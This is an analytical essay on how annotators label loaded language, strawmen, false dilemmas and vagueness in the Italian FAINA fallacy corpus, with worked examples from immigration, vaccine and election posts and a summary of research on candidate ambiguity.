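To show how obvious the vocabulary of loaded language can be, Atzeni, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *TiGRO at FadeIT*, quote a post that they translate as "Invasion: 900 immigrants depart from Libya; NGOs are bringing them here". The Italian "invasione" is one of the ten words most typical of the category in FAINA. An invasion is a hostile entry, usually by an army, but the writer mentions only people whom charities are bringing to Italy. The post fits the definition well because only the word "invasion" suggests that these people are hostile and that Italy should defend itself.

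Even if the writer meant "invasion" only as a figure of speech for a large number, it is an exaggeration, because 900 people amount to about one for every 65,000 residents of Italy. A larger number would make it less of an exaggeration, but the word would still be literally false because the migrants are not an army.

The same word is an ordinary description of Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine, because Russian troops crossed the border by force. Annotators therefore cannot identify loaded language from a list of words.

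"Massacre" is a harder case for the FAINA definition. The word accurately describes the killing of about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in 1995, and it also has strong emotional force. Someone who uses it to argue for prosecuting the commanders presumably hopes it will move people. Taken literally, the definition covers that use, although most readers would say the emotion comes from the event and not from a trick of wording. An annotator can draw that distinction only if she knows what happened, but under the guidelines she must set aside whether statements are true.

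Translation can add to the problem. One FAINA post recalls a shipwreck off Lampedusa that killed 368 migrants and calls it a "strage". Italians use this word for events with many deaths, including accidents. Ramponi and colleagues translate it as "massacre", which in English suggests that somebody killed the migrants on purpose.

People on each side of the immigration debate hear the other side's term, "illegal" or "undocumented" immigrants, as loaded. Supporters of deportation may hear "undocumented" as an attempt to pass off an offence as missing paperwork, while opponents may hear "illegal" as condemning the whole person. Both words can also be inaccurate. Someone who has overstayed a visa may have plenty of documents, and an asylum seeker who crossed the border without permission may be waiting lawfully for a decision.

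FAINA gives only weak evidence of how annotators treat such words. The ten words most typical of name calling include "clandestini", an Italian word for immigrants without legal status, but also "migranti" and "immigrati", the ordinary words for migrants and immigrants. Annotators include the target of the insult in the span, so a neutral word can rank highly just because people often attach insults to it. The list therefore does not show that annotators objected to "clandestini" itself.

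A group's own name for itself does not count as name calling under the FAINA rule, since its members identify with it, but it can still be loaded. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" both name a movement by a value that few people would reject. A reporter who writes that a pro-life group held a march is only identifying the marchers, while a campaigner who writes "if you care about children, vote pro-life" is using the name as part of the argument.

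Some groups also reclaim insults. Macagno and Rossi note that a slur can lose its derogatory force when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. To recognise such uses, an annotator needs to know who is speaking. The published version of FAINA has no information about who wrote the posts, so anyone relabelling it would have to guess from the text.

Quotation raises a similar difficulty. According to Macagno and Rossi, speakers can also cancel a slur's force by quoting it to object to it. Ramponi and colleagues nevertheless tell annotators to label fallacies even when part of the argument comes from someone else, with an exception for reported testimony. Suppose a critic writes, "The minister calls 900 people an 'invasion'. He should apologise." An annotator who read the rule literally would label "invasion" even though the post condemns its use. A researcher who counted loaded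 words by party would then attribute the minister's word to the critic's party.

FAINA annotators also label ironic posts. One writer refers to the "welcoming and humanitarian French", who no longer want the migrants aboard a rescue ship. The adjectives are compliments, but the writer means the opposite. An annotator could label them as loaded language without deciding whether they are positive or negative, since loaded words can be either. Software that tried to identify whom a post praises would need to recognise the irony.

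### Is any vocabulary neutral?

Some language theorists would say that these cases are hard because annotators are looking for something that does not exist. Macagno and Walton discuss a version of this view from Edward Schiappa, who studies how definitions persuade. In his account, every name draws attention to some features of a thing and away from others, and a definition carries beliefs and values. What counts as "death", for instance, depends on whether one takes a medical, legal or moral view.

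The argument against the label is that no word for a disputed subject is neutral. People who disagree about a subject usually disagree about which of its features matter, and any word for it will stress features that one side considers important. Familiar words also sound neutral to annotators. A person who reads about a "flood of immigrants" every morning may stop noticing that "flood" is a metaphor for a disaster. On this view, annotators who label a word as loaded are recording how much it differs from the words they would have used themselves.

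The FAINA counts are consistent with this but do not prove it. After five rounds of discussion, one annotator had marked 1,064 spans of loaded language and the other 1,420, a third more. The two clearly had different thresholds, but one may just have been readier to mark exclamation marks, and the totals do not show whether either was harder on one political side. A better test would be to give the same posts to annotators with opposing politics and see whether each group mostly marked the other side's words.

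The argument also applies to only part of the category. Three of the ten words most typical of loaded language in FAINA are vulgarities, and people who disagree about immigration can still agree that a word like "shit" is strong.

For the contested words, the argument shows that no description is completely neutral, but annotators don't need one that is. They only need to compare two descriptions of the same thing. Macagno and Walton give four ways, taken from Schiappa, to describe a tree being felled. One is simply that a tree is being cut down. In another, somebody is "murdering" the tree, which adds an accusation but no further fact about the felling. In a third, a "cylindrical organic object" is rotating from vertical to horizontal. This has even less emotional force than the first, but it is a worse description because it hides what is happening. (In the fourth, a mean old man is cutting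 down a nice shady tree.)

This suggests a practical test in which the annotator replaces the suspect word with a plainer one and checks what the sentence has lost. If it has lost a judgement but no facts, the word was loaded. If it has lost facts as well, the word was also descriptive, and its emotional force may come from what it describes. The table shows the results of this test for some of the cases above.

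| Word and use | Plainer substitute | Facts lost | Judgement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lunacy", for a speed limit | "Plan" | None | The plan is foolish |
| "Invasion", for 900 migrants | "Crossing" | None | The migrants are hostile |
| "Invasion", for Russia's attack on Ukraine | "Operation" | Troops entered another country by force | Russia did wrong |
| "Massacre", for Srebrenica | "Deaths" | Soldiers killed the victims deliberately | The killers did wrong |
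| "Illegal immigrant" | "Immigrant without a residence permit" | None, if a permit is what the person lacks | The person is a criminal |
| "Undocumented immigrant" | "Immigrant without a residence permit" | None, if a permit is what the person lacks | The problem is only paperwork |

The test requires some knowledge of the facts, so annotators could not apply it fully while following the FAINA rule on truth. It can also show only that a word adds a judgement, not that the judgement is unfair. To assess fairness, an annotator can use Macagno's question and check whether the writer gives any other reason. "This plan is lunacy, because it would close the only road to the hospital" contains a loaded word, but it also gives a reason that readers can examine to decide whether the word is justified.

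People who disagree can sometimes quickly find a substitute for a loaded word. Macagno and Walton quote a television interview in which Barry Lynn, a minister who campaigned for the separation of church and state, criticised the head of a government agency for holding a daily "religious ritual". The interviewer objected that "ritual" was a loaded term. Lynn agreed, called it a prayer session instead, and carried on with his criticism, which did not depend on the word.

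Some loaded terms have no neutral substitute. In the abortion debate, one side says "unborn child" and the other says "fetus". Some opponents of abortion think the medical term leaves out the most important fact, which is that the fetus is a child. To their critics, that is the point in dispute. The substitution test cannot settle the matter because the two sides disagree about what the facts are. The neutral-vocabulary argument is right in this case, and the most an annotator can do is treat the two terms alike, by labelling both or neither.

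## Strawmen and false dilemmas

Strawmen and false dilemmas are harder for annotators to spot than swear words, which can be recognised without knowing about the dispute behind a post, because the post often leaves out what the opponent said or which options were available. Neither is common. According to Atzeni and colleagues, strawmen occur in 5% of the 1,152 posts that the FadeIT organisers released for training, and false dilemmas in about 3%.

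### Four conditions for a strawman

Ramponi and colleagues define a strawman as a distortion of someone else's argument that the writer tears down before concluding that the real argument has fallen too. The definition contains four conditions:

1. The writer attributes a position to someone.
2. The attribution is inaccurate.
3. The writer attacks the inaccurate version.
4. The writer treats the attack as settling the matter.

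A post that fails any of these conditions is not a strawman. Suppose a mayor proposes a 30 km/h limit near schools. A resident who writes "Banning cars would ruin this town" has attributed nothing to her, unless he posts it as a reply to her announcement. A resident who quotes the plan correctly and calls it idiotic is rude but hasn't misrepresented it. A newspaper that misreports the limit as 20 km/h has made a mistake without attacking anything. And a resident who writes "Next she'll ban cars altogether! Seriously, though, has anyone costed the signs?" has exaggerated the plan without claiming to have refuted it.

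Piskorski and colleagues give a real example from a Bulgarian debate. The speaker tells a Mr Ivanov that it makes a huge difference whether the national flag stands on the left or on the right. If Ivanov says it doesn't matter, the speaker argues, then he doesn't care about the status of the flag or where the coat of arms goes. The speaker is attributing to Ivanov an indifference to national symbols, which goes well beyond a view about where to put a flag. Few politicians would defend such indifference, so attributing it to him is itself an attack. It is less clear whether the example meets the fourth condition, because the speaker also mentions protocol, which is a fair reason to care about the flag's position.

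*Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) points out that a question can convey a strawman, because a strawman is strictly an attack on someone else's argument and not an argument of its own. In the FAINA guidelines' example, the Italian news programme TG1 has reported that landings on Lampedusa are continuing thanks to good weather, and the writer asks whether we want a force 8 sea to get rid of the migrants. The writer treats the newsreader's explanation of why landings are continuing as a wish for storms.

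Because the post quotes the headline, an annotator can compare it with the post's version without looking anything up, but she still has to use her judgement. The headline begins "Complice il bel tempo", an everyday Italian phrase for "helped by the good weather", but "complice" also means "accomplice". The post's writer may have felt the word made the landings sound like a crime.

### What counts as an inaccurate attribution

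The second condition seems to require comparing the attribution with the opponent's real position. In *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, Lewiński (2020) doubts that people always have a real position. He imagines a job applicant who says he has written "a number of books" and an interviewer who can find only one. The applicant is counting books with several authors and a finished manuscript, while the interviewer counts only published books with him as sole or first author. Both meanings are defensible, so they are arguing about what should count as a book, and the interviewer hasn't misrepresented anything.

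Some restatements are still plainly wrong. If one diner says that the food was bland and another replies that it wasn't inedible, the reply is a strawman, because "bland" can't reasonably mean "inedible". Lewiński also discusses a speaker called Barbara, who wants more support for young parents because of the "financial charges" of having a child. An opponent who claims she said that children bring "financial ruin" exaggerates her wording. If he claims she said that "it only is about the money", he adds a conclusion she never drew. But "parents are under economic pressure" is an acceptable paraphrase.

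Suppose Barbara had once admitted in private that money was all that mattered. Lewiński argues that she could still fairly object to the second version in a public debate. This makes annotation easier, because annotators can compare a post with what the opponent said publicly without having to work out her private beliefs.

Oswald and Lewiński suggest that a critic may choose an uncharitable interpretation if it is a plausible reading of the words in their context. How uncharitable the critic may be depends on the setting. A teacher should give a pupil the benefit of the doubt, but a lawyer cross-examining a witness need not. Lewiński puts political debates among the settings where people expect both loose wording and uncharitable readings. By that standard, many hostile restatements in political posts are not strawmen.

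That standard may be too lenient for posts on social media. In a live debate, the opponent can correct a misreading at once, and the audience has usually heard the original. Followers who see only the critic's post can't compare it with the original. Oswald and Lewiński themselves argue that fallacies succeed by keeping critical information out of the audience's mind. If labelling is meant to protect readers, annotators have a reason to be stricter than a debate judge. The FAINA guidelines do not specify which standard to use.

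### Distorting, selecting and inventing opponents

Textbooks usually describe a straw man only as the distortion of a real claim. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a second form, in which the writer picks an unusually weak opponent and treats that person as representative. *Don't Feed the Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) calls this the "weak man" and also describes a "hollow man", in which the writer invents the opponent. Annotators need different information to recognise each form.

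| Form | What the writer does | What an annotator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Misstates what a real opponent said | What the opponent said, and in what context |
| Weak man | Refutes a real but weak argument as if it were the best one | Which other arguments that side has made |
| Hollow man | Refutes a position that nobody holds | Whether anybody holds it |

Aikin and Casey illustrate the weak man with an argument about eating local food. A supporter says that local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, avoids long-distance transport and sustains the local economy. A critic replies that the fuel savings from transport are tiny, so the whole movement is ludicrous. The critic may be right about the fuel and hasn't misquoted anyone, but has ignored the other reasons.

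Social media makes weak-man arguments easy to produce, because a writer can search thousands of replies for the silliest one and post a screenshot of it. The screenshot is accurate, so the post doesn't fit FAINA's definition of a strawman, which requires distortion. An annotator might label it as a hasty generalisation instead if the writer draws a conclusion about the whole opposing side.

The usual sign of a hollow man is a phrase such as "some say". One of Aikin and Casey's examples is a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan wrote that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life. She invented a speech for the men but did not identify any of them.

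It is hard to show that nobody holds a position. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, somebody has probably defended almost any view, and once the writer of a post finds that person, the hollow man becomes a weak man. A vague attribution can also refer to someone real. For example, American presidents traditionally avoid naming their opponents in the State of the Union address, but listeners know whom they mean.

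All three forms can be harmless. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a music teacher exaggerates by telling a pupil that the playing sounds like a tortured cat, to make the pupil listen to the intonation. In another, a speaker mocks a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle, but the speaker doesn't suggest that opponents of gay marriage have no better arguments. Aikin and Casey conclude that these tactics become fallacious when someone uses them to end a discussion too early and to make the other side look incompetent. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) asks whether professors commit the selection form in their ordinary teaching.

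The fourth condition is therefore the important one, and it is difficult to apply to short posts. A columnist can refute a weak argument in one paragraph and turn to a better one in the next, but a Twitter user has room for only one argument, so almost any attack can look as if it is meant to be decisive.

### The vaccine post

Atzeni and colleagues illustrate the strawman category with a post from the FadeIT data about how to share out COVID-19 vaccines among Italy's regions. The writer criticises a politician in four steps:

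1. She proposes distributing vaccines "also based on regional GDP", meaning partly by the size of each region's economy.
2. "In short", she thinks richer regions should have better protection from the virus than poorer ones.
3. Her next idea might be to vaccinate white people but not black people.
4. "Shame."

There is a good case for calling this a strawman. The politician's word "also" implies that GDP would be one criterion among several, but the writer's restatement omits the others and presents a method of distribution as a moral view. She may have argued that closed factories in the richest regions would hurt the whole country, which does not imply that people there deserve more protection. Nothing in the quoted words concerns race.

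The restatement could also be a fair description of what the proposal would do. Doses were scarce, so giving any weight to GDP would move some of them from poorer regions to richer ones, whatever the politician's reasons. Critics are entitled to point out consequences that a proposer would prefer not to mention. The Italian wording slightly supports this reading, because "in short" translates "in pratica", which literally means "in practice".

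Which reading is right depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose two regions with equal populations share 100,000 doses, and region A's economy is 1.5 times the size of region B's. If officials distribute 80% of the doses by population and 20% by GDP, A gets 40,000 + 12,000 = 52,000 and B gets 40,000 + 8,000 = 48,000, so the richer region does get more protection.

Now suppose that officials also count infections, and B has three times as many as A. They distribute 60% of the doses by population, 20% by GDP and 20% by infections:

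- Region A gets 30,000 + 12,000 + 5,000 = 47,000.
- Region B gets 30,000 + 8,000 + 15,000 = 53,000.

The poorer region now gets more doses, so the restatement is wrong. The critic could still correctly say that the GDP criterion helps the richer region, A. It would get only 45,000 doses if that criterion were dropped and 80% of the doses were distributed by population.

To choose between the readings, an annotator would have to look up:

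- the other criteria, and how much weight each would have
- whether GDP would affect the number of doses or only the order of delivery
- the reasons the politician gave
- whether she had clarified the proposal before the critic wrote the post

The published data makes this harder, because Ramponi and colleagues replaced user names and links with placeholders, but someone relabelling the post could still search for the quoted phrase.

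The annotator should also avoid improving the proposal. Aikin and Casey call this "iron manning", and warn that it can make a fair critic look like someone attacking a strawman. In a 2012 television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl pointed out that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, which the Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency. That claim is much better, but Stahl hadn't challenged it. Similarly, an annotator who thinks of a sophisticated reason for using GDP should not blame the critic for ignoring it unless the politician gave that reason.

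The question about race makes the post even harder to label. Helwe and colleagues have a separate category for this move, the appeal to ridicule. Their example is a speaker who responds to a plan to cut carbon emissions by asking whether we are all going to stop breathing next. FAINA has no such category, so an annotator could count the question as part of the strawman, or label it a slippery slope or a false analogy. Two annotators might therefore both label the post a strawman, one because of the restatement and the other because of the question.

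From the text alone, the strawman label is reasonable but unproven. The best evidence for it is that the writer presents unequal protection as the politician's own view ("for her"), not just as an effect of her plan.

### Checking what the opponent said

The FAINA guidelines tell annotators to ignore whether statements are true, but the strawman label for "she wants richer regions to have better protection" depends on whether that statement is true. One solution would be to apply the rule only to claims about the topic, such as how well vaccines work, and to let annotators check claims about what other people said. The guidelines don't make that distinction or say whether annotators should look up what the other person originally said. Helwe and colleagues, by contrast, encourage annotators to use Google Search and Wikipedia.

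Strawmen are easier to check in parliamentary transcripts than in Twitter posts. Piskorski and colleagues note that annotators can detect a strawman only if they remember what the opponent said earlier. Their Bulgarian and Polish documents are parliamentary transcripts that average more than 1,100 words, so the original statement may be a few pages back. A Twitter post usually responds to something that happened elsewhere, so the original statement may not be in the text being labelled.

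Annotators who don't check a restatement against the original view have to rely on phrases such as "in short", "so you're saying" and "what next?". These phrases show that a writer is restating somebody's view, but the restatement may be accurate. For example, "In short, the cut means 200 fewer hospital beds" may be true. Annotators relying on such phrases will therefore label some fair criticism as strawmen and miss distortions in neutral wording. FAINA's two annotators marked 67 and 42 strawmen in the same posts, and the winning system in FadeIT's post-level task correctly identified none of the strawmen in the test data.

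### The logic of a false dilemma

A false dilemma typically supports an argument with this form:

1. A or B.
2. Not A.
3. Therefore, B.

A false dilemma is a valid argument whose first premise is false. The first premise is that at least one of A and B is true, the second is that A is not, and the conclusion is that B is. In politics, the second premise is often a judgement that A would be unacceptable, and writers often leave it out. For example, someone who writes "Either we scrap this scheme or the high street dies" expects readers to add that the high street must not die, and to conclude that the scheme has to go. That reasoning is fine if those really are the only two possibilities.

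Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, and they tell annotators that a false premise does not make an argument fallacious. For example, they accept "All Americans love Trump, and therefore Biden loves Trump" as valid. By the same reasoning, a fully stated false dilemma is not a fallacy either, because its conclusion follows from its premises. Yet false dilemma is one of their 23 fallacy categories, with 18 labelled cases.

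One possible defence of the false dilemma category is to treat the list of options as the conclusion of an unstated argument that no other options exist because only these two come to mind. That argument is clearly invalid, but annotators would have to assume that the writer reasoned this way. Macagno gives a simpler account, classifying a false dilemma as a way of taking disputed facts for granted, which puts the fault in the premise.

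The word "or" is also ambiguous. Suppose a councillor says, "We can repair the school roof or resurface the high street." This might mean that there are no other options, that the town can do at most one of the two, or both of these things. The table shows what each claim rules out.

| What the council does | Ruled out by "these are all the options"? | Ruled out by "you cannot have both"? |
|---|---|---|
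| Repairs the roof only | No | No |
| Resurfaces the street only | No | No |
| Does both | No | Yes |
| Does neither | Yes | No |

"Neither" includes every other use of the money, such as a new library, and a critic has to name one to refute the claim that the two projects are the only options. To refute the claim that the town cannot have both, she has to show how it could pay for them together, perhaps by borrowing.

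The two claims also support different arguments. "Roof or street; not the street; so the roof" needs only the claim that there are no other options. "Roof or street; the roof; so not the street" is valid only with the claim that the town cannot have both. Many political trade-offs have this second form. For example, a politician who says that the country must choose between jobs and the climate, and then chooses jobs, assumes that no policy could serve both.

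FAINA's definition of a false dilemma clearly covers posts that present two options and leave out a third. It covers posts that falsely claim two options can't both be chosen only if annotators count "both" as a missing option, which the guidelines don't discuss.

In their own example, the writer says that an election will be a turning point between those who put environmental sustainability first and those who defend fossil fuels. This can be faulted on both grounds. A party could do some of each, by subsidising solar panels while keeping gas power stations open, or do neither and campaign mainly on pensions. But a sympathetic reader might think the writer was only describing the main division between the parties, which would not be a false dilemma.

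The wording of a claim can also determine its label. "Either we scrap this scheme or the high street dies" is logically equivalent to "If we don't scrap this scheme, the high street will die". An annotator would probably label the first as a false dilemma and the second as a slippery slope, the category for exaggerated consequences. A count of false dilemmas would then partly measure how often writers used "either … or".

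### Hard cases for the false dilemma

An annotator can test a suspected false dilemma by trying to name the missing option. It is easy to name in an example from Helwe and colleagues, "You must either support my presidential candidacy or be against America!", because someone can support a rival and still be patriotic. A single such person refutes the claim, which amounts to saying that everyone who doesn't support the candidate is against America. The candidate has replaced the real choice, between supporting and not supporting the candidacy, with a false one.

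In a run-off between two candidates, "It's Rossi or Bianchi" is true of the result, because exactly one of them will win. The same sentence would have been a false dilemma before the first round, when other candidates were still running, so an annotator needs to know when the writer posted it.

Even in a run-off, voters have more than two options, because they can stay at home or spoil their ballots. Campaigners often deny this by saying that anyone who doesn't vote for Rossi is helping Bianchi. A Rossi supporter who stays at home cuts Rossi's lead over Bianchi by one vote, while one who switches to Bianchi cuts it by two. The campaigners are therefore partly right about Rossi's supporters, although they treat abstaining as if it were as bad as switching. They are wrong about Bianchi supporters who stay at home, because that helps Rossi.

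Abstaining may be a third option in a yes-or-no referendum. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part, so opponents of repeal can try to defeat it by staying at home. An annotator who didn't know this rule might accept "vote yes or vote no" as a complete list of options.

A referendum with two options can leave more than two policies open. In the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum, a vote to leave the European Union was compatible with staying in its single market, as Norway does, or with leaving that too. "Vote yes to this reform or live with corruption for ever" is a false dilemma even on a yes-or-no ballot, because parliament could pass a different reform after a no vote.

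The claim "There is no alternative" presents only one option. Piskorski and colleagues call their category "false dilemma or no choice" and include cases where the author tells the audience exactly what to do. Their example begins "There is no alternative to Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine" and adds that one either takes it or dies. Both parts are false, since other companies made vaccines and most unvaccinated people who caught the virus survived. FAINA's definition mentions only two options or sides, so an annotator using it could either treat "disaster" as the unstated second option or label the claim as evading the burden of proof instead.

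Politicians who say "there is no alternative" normally mean that there is no acceptable alternative, which can be reasonable. The literal claim is almost always false, because doing nothing is usually possible. A surgeon who says it about an emergency operation means that the patient would otherwise die, and can explain why. A finance minister who says it about spending cuts may mean only that the government refuses to raise taxes. Voters will disagree about whether this is a false dilemma, because some would accept higher taxes and others think higher taxes would ruin the economy.

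Annotators labelling false dilemmas have to decide which omitted options are realistic enough to count. If every conceivable option counted, all dilemmas would be false. If only the options a government was considering counted, it could make any dilemma true by refusing to discuss the others. A reasonable rule would be to count an option if the people making the decision have the power to choose it and some of those affected would seriously want it. Even so, annotators with different politics will sometimes disagree about what is realistic.

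**Obvious exaggeration.** Someone who writes "Either this meeting ends or I do" is joking, not claiming that there are only two possibilities. FAINA annotators label ironic posts too, but the guidelines don't discuss jokes like this one. It helps to remove the exaggeration and see what remains. "Either we scrap this scheme or the high street dies" becomes "this scheme will drive away some of the shops' customers", a reason that readers can check. The candidate's claim about America becomes "I would be good for America", for which he has given no reason.

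Piskorski and colleagues apply the false dilemma category broadly in a Polish example, in which a speaker calls the subject of a debate "a matter of life and death". People generally use this phrase to say that something is very important, without offering a choice between two options. In a debate about abortion or war, the speaker might also mean it literally. In either case, an annotator who followed the written definition closely could reasonably leave it unlabelled.

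### What annotators mark

FAINA annotators mark both the reported argument and the attack for a strawman, and both options for a false dilemma. This helps readers see how the fallacy works. In the invented post about the mayor, marking only "strand every pensioner" or "the high street dies" would leave out what the writer was responding to or comparing.

The strawman rule leaves the start of the span unclear when a post contains both the original claim and the distorted one. In the vaccine post, "the reported argument" could mean the politician's quoted proposal or the writer's restatement of it. The rule therefore allows either a span that begins with the proposal and covers all 44 words of the Italian text, or one that begins with "in pratica" and covers 32. The longer span is more useful because it lets readers compare the two versions.

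Many posts contain only the distorted version of an opponent's claim. For example, a resident might write "They're taking our cars now. Over my dead body" without mentioning the council's proposed speed limit. An annotator who knows about the proposal can mark the whole post as a strawman, but readers who see only the highlighted text will not learn what was distorted. The templates that Helwe and colleagues use avoid this problem because annotators have to write down the opponent's original claim.

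The false-dilemma rule is easy to follow when a post contains "either … or", but it doesn't cover posts that only imply the second option, such as "there is no alternative". Annotators can mark the one option in the text or decide that the category doesn't apply. They also have nowhere to record the option that the writer left out, although that option is the evidence for the label. A short note naming it ("the council could try the limit for six months") would let other people judge whether it was realistic.

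## Vagueness

The writer of a vague post leaves something out, and often nobody else can say what it is, whereas an annotator can usually name the option missing from a false dilemma. Vagueness is FAINA's third most frequent category, with 1,338 spans, or 12% of the total. The label covers several kinds of unclear writing, most of which are not faults of reasoning.

### Five things under one label

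The examples in the table are invented.

| What is unclear | Example | Fault of reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| A borderline term | "Many residents oppose the speed limit" | Only if the conclusion depends on how many |
| An ambiguity | "A tax cut for pensioners and students on low incomes" | No |
| An equivocation | "The law protects freedom of movement, and a speed limit restricts my movement, so it's illegal" | Yes |
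| A missing detail | "The crossing will be made safe" | Only if the conclusion needs the detail |
| Deliberate obscurity | "We are committed to modern care", in answer to "Will the hospital close?" | Usually not, because there is no argument |

Philosophers generally keep the word "vague" for terms that have borderline cases. In a town of 10,000 people, 4,000 opponents of a speed limit are clearly "many" and 3 are not, but 200 is a borderline case. The vagueness is harmless if the writer only means that the limit has opponents. It matters if the writer concludes that the council must give way, because 200 objections might not justify that. Vague terms also allow a well-known kind of bad argument, which claims that if 30 km/h is safe near a school, so is 31, and then 32, until it reaches the conclusion that 90 is safe.

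An ambiguous phrase has two or more readings, each of which may be definite. For example, a phrase describing a tax cut might mean that it goes to all pensioners or only to poor ones. The writer may not have noticed the ambiguity, although the two versions would cost very different amounts.

In an equivocation, a word or phrase changes meaning partway through an argument. For example, a driver might appeal to freedom of movement when complaining about how fast he can go, but freedom of movement is the right to travel and to live where one chooses. The European Commission's 2023 annotation guidelines give another example, in which a speaker argues that it is good to "listen to" victims of theft, so if they want the thief shot, somebody should shoot him. "Listen to" first means hearing people out and then means obeying them. The conclusion follows only if the phrase keeps one meaning throughout,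 but then one of the premises is false.

A sentence can lack detail even if every word in it is clear. The promise about the crossing leaves out who will do the work, when, and at what cost. A writer can also give one detail exactly and omit another, as in "Somebody took €12,417 from the school fund".

Deliberate obscurity is a motive rather than a kind of wording, and a writer can be deliberately obscure by any of the other four means. The answer about the hospital contains no inference that could be invalid. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would still call it a fallacy because it breaks their rule against unclear language and leaves the questioner with nothing to dispute.

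### Two definitions

Ramponi and colleagues apply the vagueness label to ambiguous words that either shift in meaning during an argument or stay vague, so that readers might interpret them in a skewed way. Because the category includes equivocation, FAINA's labels do not distinguish spans that contain a flawed argument from those that contain only a vague word. Their grouping of the 20 types places vagueness under both insufficient proof and simplification.

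Their guidelines list some Italian expressions that often signal vagueness: "molti" (many), "quasi" (almost), "circa" (about) and "ecc." (etc.). Annotators skip vague phrases that neither help to influence the audience nor risk causing ambiguity, such as "dopo mesi" (after months). The same phrase appears in an example of another fallacy, in which the writer has had the car washed and is therefore sure that it will rain soon "after months of drought". The exact length of the drought doesn't affect that argument.

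The cue words are a poor guide by themselves. The Institut Jean Nicod, a research institute in Paris, and the company Mondeca built a tool called VAGO that looks up vague words in a dictionary. According to *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021), the tool sorts them into four types:

- **Approximation**, such as "roughly".
- **Generality**, such as "some" or "at most".
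- **Degree**, such as "tall".
- **Combinatorial vagueness**, for words such as "intelligent" that combine several standards at once.

VAGO is built on the assumption that words of degree and combinatorial words are the main source of subjectivity. "Roughly 20" is tied to the number 20, and "some students" literally means more than zero, but people can disagree endlessly about who is intelligent. On that view, FAINA's cue "circa" ("roughly") marks one of the least subjective kinds of vagueness.

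Matching words against a dictionary also labels far too many sentences as vague. The original version of VAGO labelled a sentence vague if it contained even one marker, and *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (2023) gives "important" as an example of a marker. Few political posts would avoid the label under that rule. VAGO does have rules that cancel the label in some grammatical contexts, which makes sense because "tall" is vague alone but exact in "two metres tall".

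Piskorski and colleagues use the European Commission's category "Obfuscation, Intentional Vagueness, Confusion" for their Slavic corpus. It covers words that are deliberately unclear, so that the audience can supply its own interpretation, and answers that intentionally avoid the question. The main difference from FAINA's label is that the vagueness must be deliberate, so a post that is muddled by accident could get FAINA's label but not this one. When FAINA annotators cannot tell what the writer intended, they consider whether readers could misunderstand the post.

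Some examples in this category are hard to reconcile with its definition. One of the Commission's examples is a Polish speaker who says that one shouldn't go deeper into the subject, just as the contractor didn't deepen the canal, which kayaks will now use instead of ships. This is a pun on the verb for "deepen", and its meaning is clear. Piskorski and colleagues include a Russian writer's description of the expensive dollar as a "vacuum cleaner" for capital from all over the world. Most readers will understand that investors are moving their money into dollars. The Commission's invented plan to "hex-develop the blockchain" is a better example because the phrase is meaningless.

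The Commission also tells annotators to leave a passage unlabelled when in doubt. Its category accounts for about 3% of the labelled spans in the Slavic corpus, a quarter of the share for vagueness in FAINA. The stricter rules may explain part of this gap, but the two collections also differ in language, type of text and list of categories.

### Why politicians gain from being unclear

A candidate who takes a precise position on taxes disappoints everyone who wanted a different one. A vague candidate may keep those voters, unless they dislike vagueness itself. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested this on 1,001 American adults in August 2007:

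1. Respondents said how much they wanted the government to increase or cut services such as health and education, on a seven-step scale.
2. They chose between two unnamed candidates. One took a precise position, such as a medium cut. The other typically said that services should increase, or decrease, but not by how much.
3. Half of the respondents saw candidates labelled Democrat and Republican, and the other half saw only letters.
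4. They later chose between similar pairs in which both candidates were precise, so the researchers could see who changed sides because of the vagueness.
5. They guessed where on the scale a vague candidate really stood.

Averaged over all match-ups, respondents chose the vague candidate half of the time, but the share depended on the precise candidate's position. Suppose a voter wants services to stay as they are, one candidate proposes a medium cut, and the other wants an unspecified increase. The middle of the vague candidate's range is a medium increase, so both candidates are equally far from the voter. In match-ups like this without party labels, 64% chose the vague candidate, perhaps hoping for a small increase. When the precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32% did. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that in those cases some respondents read the description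 of the vague candidate as criticism. The result might also mean that voters accept vagueness when it gives them hope, and otherwise prefer to know what they are getting.

Party labels made vagueness more useful to candidates. Respondents placed vague candidates from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They placed vague candidates from the other party 0.11 steps further away than the middle, a difference small enough to be chance. When their own party's candidate became vague, 7 of the 14 respondents who had preferred the opponent when both were precise switched to their party's candidate. Only 1 of the 100 who had already supported their party's candidate stopped doing so. The net gain was 5.3 percentage points, but it depends on very few people. When the other party's candidate became vague, that candidate gained four respondents and lost four.

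These results support the part of FAINA's definition about skewed interpretation. The respondents read the same words, and supporters interpreted them in their own favour. However, the average effect was only a third of a step, and the experiment covered one issue.

Candidates often use this sort of vagueness. Tomz and Van Houweling collected 489 tax proposals from 44 debates in the 2008 presidential campaign. Of the 429 about the level of taxes, 48% were specific, 41% gave a direction without an amount, and nearly all the rest ruled out either an increase or a cut without saying whether taxes would otherwise change. Only 1% were completely vague. Candidates can also state a clear goal without saying how they would reach it. In 1952, Dwight Eisenhower promised "I shall go to Korea" to end the war there, but he didn't say what he would do once he arrived.

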